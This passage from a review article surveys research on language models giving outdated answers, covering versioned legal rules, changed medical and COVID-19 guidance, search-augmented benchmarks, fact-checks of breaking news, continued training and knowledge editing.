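Having to select a version by date lowered the models' scores by about 19 points when the documents were in the prompt. It did not lower their scores when they answered from memory, probably because they remembered so little of these rules that they rarely had more than one version to choose from. The best model reached 68% on the third task and 28% on the last. Under the strict scoring, an answer with the right duty rate but the wrong date could earn no points.

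Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models follow a confident answer from their own memory over the official text, but their last task doesn't show that, because the wrong version came from the prompt. The study also doesn't test how knowledge goes out of date, since they chose models whose cutoffs were supposed to cover all the documents. GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff of June 2024 is too early to do so. They acknowledge that a low score when a model answers from memory may mean that a document was never in the training data.

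### Medical verdicts that changed

Medicine has no official date on which an old finding stops being valid, but successive reviews of the same question can show roughly when it did. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses the research on medical questions and often reviews the same question again years later. A language model turned 16,501 review summaries, published between 2000 and January 2024, into a dataset called MedRevQA, in which each question has a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information.

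Of the 1,535 questions with more than one review, 512 (a third) had a verdict that changed. Those 512 questions form MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. Vladika and colleagues interpret this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge. However, there were three possible verdicts, so random guessing would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. Only the higher figures, such as DeepSeek-V3's 41%, are clearly above that.

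Six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old verdicts and two with the new ones, but these differences may come from the models' habits of favoring certain answers. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match the old verdict on 46% of the questions and the latest on 31%, while one that always answered "supported" would match 30% and 43%.

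The cutoff can't be the main cause, because most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023 and could have been in the models' training data. Vladika and colleagues searched the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, and found that the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. Older verdicts have had more time to be written about.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of outdated medical knowledge. It uses 721 multiple-choice questions that each name a clinical guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the one from an earlier edition, two other plausible treatments and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the earlier one 15% and the other two treatments together only 3%. The earlier recommendation made up 84%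 of these wrong choices, compared with the third expected if the errors had been random. Part of this excess may arise because advice that experts once gave is more convincing than an invented alternative.

When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to ask for the earlier guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they had been for the current one. The researchers suspect that models forget older guidance during training. The models may also have ignored the year and chosen the treatment they had learned was best. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations in simulated guideline changes.

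### A COVID-19 guideline on either side of the cutoff

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, without a sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guidelines often adopt findings that journals have already published, so a model may choose the new recommendation even if its training data didn't include the guideline.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, instead reports a sharp difference between models with earlier and later cutoffs. It tests models on 363 multiple-choice questions about advice that changed between the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data extend past the second version, all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly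 worse. The paper concludes that the period covered by the training data, and not just model size, explains the gains.

The models with earlier cutoffs are also older and weaker, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the cutoff from the effect of general ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo might well do worse than GPT-5 on medical questions whose answers never changed, and the abstract describes no such control questions. Including them would help separate the two effects, as would comparing two models of similar ability with cutoffs on either side of June 2023.

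GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored close to the maximum, so their similar scores don't settle whether the training cutoffs affected the results either. The cutoffs are also uncertain, and a later version, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), calls them "assumed". The missing guideline plausibly hurt the older models, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### An old limit in advice about lead

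These test questions all concern a rule or finding that the researchers know has changed. A model can also use an outdated rule to answer a question that doesn't mention rules or dates. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. The model relied on standards from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which allow higher levels, and didn't mention that its information might be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues object that 15 micrograms is now the limit in the European Union, under rules from early 2024, after the model's cutoff.

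The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024) does set a limit of 15, but a transitional limit of 30 applies until 31 December 2028. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026), the limit of 30 replaced one of 70 on 10 April 2026. A worker with a level of 15 was far below the binding EU limit when Pęzik and colleagues published their example in 2025, and is still below it in October 2026. But the directive calls for detailed medical surveillance above 9 micrograms, so this worker does need monitoring.

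The model may also have used the wrong country's law rather than an outdated one. An EU directive doesn't change American law, and OSHA's standards are the right source for a factory in Ohio. A useful reply would have named the country and the date of the rule it relied on, or asked where the workers were.

Pęzik and colleagues warn that even a model with a search tool may not recognise that such a question depends on current rules. The date filter for German statutes wouldn't help either, because the question contains no date to extract.

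## How far web search and further training repair the gap

A search tool could have found the current European limit for lead, but only if the system had first recognised that the limit might have changed. To get any changed fact from the web, a system has to recognise that possibility, search, retrieve a current page, give it more weight than older pages and the model's own memory, and then answer from it.

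Each step can fail. A model whose data end in spring 2023 may answer "Rishi Sunak" without searching when asked who the British prime minister is. It may search for "Prime Minister Sunak" and get pages about him. It may retrieve only a profile from 2023, or also find a current page but still follow the old one. Small error rates add up. A system that got each of the five steps right 95% of the time, independently, would answer 77% of such questions correctly (0.95⁵). This is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and a model can sometimes answer from memory when the search fails.

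### FreshQA and early gains from search

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of search-supported answers in *FreshLLMs*. Their question set, FreshQA, has 600 questions of four types, and they tested models on 500 of them in April 2023. They gave GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, five worked examples and ten dated snippets for each question, mostly from Google results and sorted from oldest to newest. Under their strict scoring, a response received no credit if it contained any false or outdated claim.

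| Question type | Example | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | What breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | 64% | 94% |
| Slow-changing (over several years) | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | 4% | 78% |
| Fast-changing (within a year) | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? | 12% | 59% |
| False premise | What did Donald Trump first tweet in 2022, after Elon Musk unbanned him? (He didn't tweet that year.) | 34% | 71% |

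Search raised overall accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6%. But it added 30 percentage points even on questions whose answers never change, so part of the gain came from correcting ordinary errors rather than outdated knowledge. Increasing the number of search snippets from one to fifteen raised accuracy from 61% to 78%.

Vu and colleagues also tried telling the models to check whether a question's premise was valid. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions with false premises from 36% to 60%, but cut its accuracy on all other questions from 63% to 27%. A model told to check for false claims also rejects more true ones, which is the same problem that occurs when models deny real events.

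These results are now dated. FreshQA's answers are still updated, but its questions stay the same, and newer models can answer many of them from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on FreshQA without internet access, about the same as GPT-4 had scored only with search. In the same test, no model scored above 48% on the fast-changing questions.

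### What current systems gain

The 200 questions in LiveNewsBench's hand-checked set concern news from November and December 2025, and their answers shouldn't change later. GPT-5.2 scored 21.5% without search, partly through good guesses, 74% with a search tool that the researchers built, and 90% with OpenAI's own search service. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 10% to 84.5% with the researchers' tool.

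Search helps less when the answer keeps changing. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) selected 144 questions about fast-changing facts from FreshQA and two harder sets.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 51% |
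| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 17% |

Changing facts are only part of the reason for the lower scores. Another is that 64 of the questions came from SealQA, where questions were revised until leading models failed them. On the 49 FreshQA questions, GPT-5.4 with search scored 86%. LiveNewsBench is still probably easier in one respect, because a question about a new event has no older answer that a model could give by mistake.

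### Deciding whether to search

Models usually search when a question obviously needs it. In *Look It Up* (2025), they did so for 87.5% to 93.9% of questions that nobody could answer reliably without current information, and answered the rest from memory.

A question's wording seems to influence whether a model searches the web. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions meant to lie outside their knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but for only 77% to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 34% and 2%, respectively. The researchers chose their list of time words after seeing the results and describe it as crude, but the gap is a problem for everyday questions because people who ask who runs a company or what a safety limit is rarely add "as of today".

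Systems also differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT searched the web on 14% of 1,000 user prompts, and Claude on 83% of the same prompts. Many prompts don't need a search, so these rates alone don't show which system made better choices.

A model with a search tool can therefore still give an outdated answer. ChatGPT may have denied Maduro's capture because it didn't search. In Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, an informal five-question comparison from September 2026, Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest, although search was on and Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Searching every time would avoid such errors but cost more. A probe on the model's activations might reduce that cost, but nobody has shown that it does.

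### Finding a current page

Old pages stay on the web, and an old page about a changed fact matches the question as well as a new one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this affects a search. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed, then built a search engine over the current and earlier versions of the articles.

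When the ranking did not favour recent pages, the top five results included a current version for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. When it did, outdated versions appeared for only 50% of the questions, but current versions also fell to 70%, probably because newer pages on other subjects pushed some of the current versions out of the top five.

Whether a model does better with its built-in search or an outside service depends on the model and the benchmark. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that built-in search beat outside services for all five models on FreshQA. On LiveNewsBench, switching from an outside service to built-in search raised GPT-5.2's score by 16 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 82% to 40%. The researchers can't explain the difference because they couldn't see how many searches the built-in tools made or how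 they ranked pages.

A system may also find the right page and not open it. On LiveNewsBench, every model searched more often than it visited pages, which suggests that models tend to answer from the short snippets in the search results. This is quick, but a snippet may omit the date or contain an old sentence from a page that has since changed.

### When old and new pages disagree

Ouyang and colleagues next gave models the passages directly, so that a failed search couldn't cause an error. They included the current date and the date each passage was last modified in the prompt, and instructed the model to prefer the most recent information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. Adding one outdated passage reduced correct answers to 81% and raised wrong ones to 15%. For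 the small Qwen-2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 77% to 54%, and wrong ones rose from 4% to 20%.

The order of the passages changed these results in opposite directions for two models. Llama-3.1-70B did better with the newest passage first (88% against 74%), while Qwen-2.5-7B did better with it last (62% against 41%). The models often gave confident wrong answers when a search had returned only outdated passages, but more often expressed uncertainty when it had returned neither the current nor the outdated passage. A search that finds only outdated passages can therefore be worse than one that finds neither.

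All three models date from 2024, and the passages were unusually hard to tell apart because the old and new versions came from the same Wikipedia article. Some newer models do better with mixed passages, including the five in *ViAdminShift* that had already learned about Vietnam's reform in training.

Hu and colleagues tested newer models with several kinds of misleading pages. They started with only the pages that support the right answer and then added others:

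| Pages added to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same plus false pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same plus false pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages lowered each model's score by about 6 percentage points, or nine questions out of 144. The false pages lowered scores more, but the researchers made those pages themselves, by inventing claims or putting new dates on old pages, so they may not be typical of what a search returns. Both models also failed about 30% of the questions when they saw only the right pages. Outdated pages therefore explain a fairly small part of the errors in this experiment.

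The models relied heavily on the dates printed with the pages. Swapping the dates of the current and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. The republished pages are therefore a particular problem, because a rule that prefers the latest page would choose an old claim with a new date. Having the model first discard unreliable pages raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43% to 58% when web addresses were visible, but it didn't help with pages that were merely outdated.

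A model may also answer from memory rather than from a page it retrieves. *ViAdminShift* summarises a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, who found that models follow a coherent text that contradicts what they learned, but often answer from memory when the prompt contains evidence for both answers. Search results about a changed fact often contain evidence for both the old and new answers.

### Search agents that lose the current date

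RT-QA is a benchmark of about 320 Chinese questions whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. A fixed answer key would go out of date, so Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, paired each question with a program that reads the answer from an official website at the moment of the test. A language model wrote the programs, and people checked them. Eight models answered the questions on six days in January 2026, all using the same tools to search the web and open pages. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best, averaging 46.5%; GPT-5.2 scored 41% and Gemini 3 Pro 37%.

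Some agents picked up a past date during the search and treated it as the current date. One question, asked on 14 January 2026, was which exhibitions open "this month" at the museum of a Chinese city, identified only as the place where a certain institute was founded on 28 October 2025. The agent correctly identified Shenzhen but then searched for exhibitions in October 2025, using the date of the founding instead of the current date in its system prompt.

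Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion and use it to explain why all eight models, surprisingly, did better on questions with two or more such preliminary steps than on questions with one. They suggest that harder questions force an agent to plan and keep the dates apart.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. On 20 January, the researchers added an instruction to prioritize the current date, and accuracy on the one-step questions overtook accuracy on the harder ones. But accuracy on the one-step questions barely changed, from 40.2% without the instruction five days earlier to 40.4% with it. The order reversed because accuracy on the harder questions fell from 44.1% to 37.3%, a difference of only four questions out of 59. In a more controlled comparison, an instruction to distinguish retrieved dates from the current date raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 28.2% to 30.6%. Temporal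 confusion clearly happens, but these results don't show that it causes a large share of the errors.

Zhou and colleagues attribute 20% of failures to date errors of all kinds and 45% to poor information gathering, which includes relying on snippets (20%) and reading only part of a page (15%). Hu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mainly because other pages misled them, not because they hadn't found the right ones. The researchers checked whether each model had retrieved the necessary evidence, then had it answer again from the right pages alone and from those pages mixed with the others.

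The two findings can both be true. RT-QA's answers are on specific websites that an agent has to open and read, and all the models it tested used the same outside search service. GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's own search, did much better with it than with outside services, and was asked about facts that change over days or weeks. The analysis by Hu and colleagues is also based on at most 94 answers marked wrong from the two models, some of which were right but didn't match an out-of-date answer key.

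### Chatbots on breaking news

In the first hours after an event, there are few reliable pages for a web search to find. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing this in February 2026. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutrally worded question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. They asked again after publication, when a search could find the article.

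Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. After it published a fact check, some models corrected their answers, often citing it. Every model that had made an error about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected it. Other errors persisted, and new ones appeared. Grok dropped a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani once the fact check was online, but then answered that he was not the mayor of New York. That answer may have been outdated, since he took office in January 2026.

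The trial doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Full Fact also chose claims that were already misleading people. Many of the errors were about whether an image was real or where a video was filmed, which a model can get wrong however recent its knowledge is.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact used the API instead of the consumer apps, and OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Full Fact's articles were online by then for the website to find, so the retest doesn't show how it would have answered on the first day.

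### Training on newer text

In continued training, a developer runs more pretraining on recent text to update the model's own knowledge. This should also help when the model fails to search the web. A useful test of the method has to check separately whether the model learns new facts, replaces outdated ones and keeps those that are still true.

Early tests of further training used Wikipedia. TemporalWiki, by Jang and colleagues (2022), uses the changes between successive copies of the encyclopedia to train and evaluate models over time. Ouyang and colleagues criticize it for comparing whole sentences, because a sentence can be edited without any fact changing. EvolvingQA, by Kim and colleagues (2024), made questions from monthly changes in 2023, with 198,109 about new facts, 23,283 about changed ones and 49,504 about unchanged ones. According to *ViAdminShift*, it also counts outdated answers,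 so it can detect when a model trained on the update still gives the old answer. EvolvingQA used T5, a much older kind of language model, so its results are weak evidence about current assistants.

*TiC-LM* (2025) works at a larger scale, with 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. A model trains on the months in chronological order. When it trained only on new pages, it forgot much of the older collections. Replay, the usual remedy, mixes some of the old text back in, and it was essential for keeping performance on the earlier months.

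But replaying old text during training hurt performance in fields that change fast. Models did worse on text from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, and on the documentation for PyTorch, a software library. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library, so no single proportion of old text suits every kind of knowledge. A likely reason for the difference is that old text about a fast-changing subject contains many outdated answers. Replay could strengthen a former office holder's name in the same way, though *TiC-LM* measured how well models handle whole subjects rather than individual offices.

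Leaving out replay wouldn't remove all the old answers, because new web crawls contain many old pages. Continued training can also change how a model behaves. This seems to have happened with PLLuM, which guessed about later events far more readily than the original Mistral Small.

Even perfect training would leave a gap between updates. In the earlier invented example, posts change hands at a rate of 0.25 a year. Suppose a developer releases an update every six months, and each one replaces every old answer but takes six months to prepare and test. The model's information is then six months old on the day of release and a year old when the next version arrives. The share of posts still unchanged falls from 88% to 78% over that period, compared with 69% for a model left alone for 18 months. More frequent training helps with slow-changing facts, but a model will always need a search to find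 yesterday's share price.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is a narrower method that alters a model's parameters to change its answer to one chosen question. A developer could change the prime minister named by the model from Sunak to Starmer without retraining it on a year of news. But other answers depend on this one, so the edited model should also give new answers when asked who the prime minister's wife is or which party the prime minister leads.

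Editing one fact in a model often fails to update the facts that follow from it. *MQuAKE*, which uses both real and invented changes, found that edited models could usually repeat the new fact but did very badly on questions that required combining it with another fact. For example, a model may correctly name Starmer as the British prime minister but still name Sunak's wife when asked who the prime minister is married to. RippleEdits, a 2024 test by Cohen and colleagues, also examines whether edits spread to these related facts.

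One real event can change many facts at once, which makes the problem larger. Vietnam's reform would have required edits for thousands of wards, including their provinces and often their names. The developer also has to know the new answer before making an edit. For a handful of important facts, it is easier to put that answer in the system prompt, as Anthropic did with the US president. If the fact changes again, the developer only has to edit a sentence.
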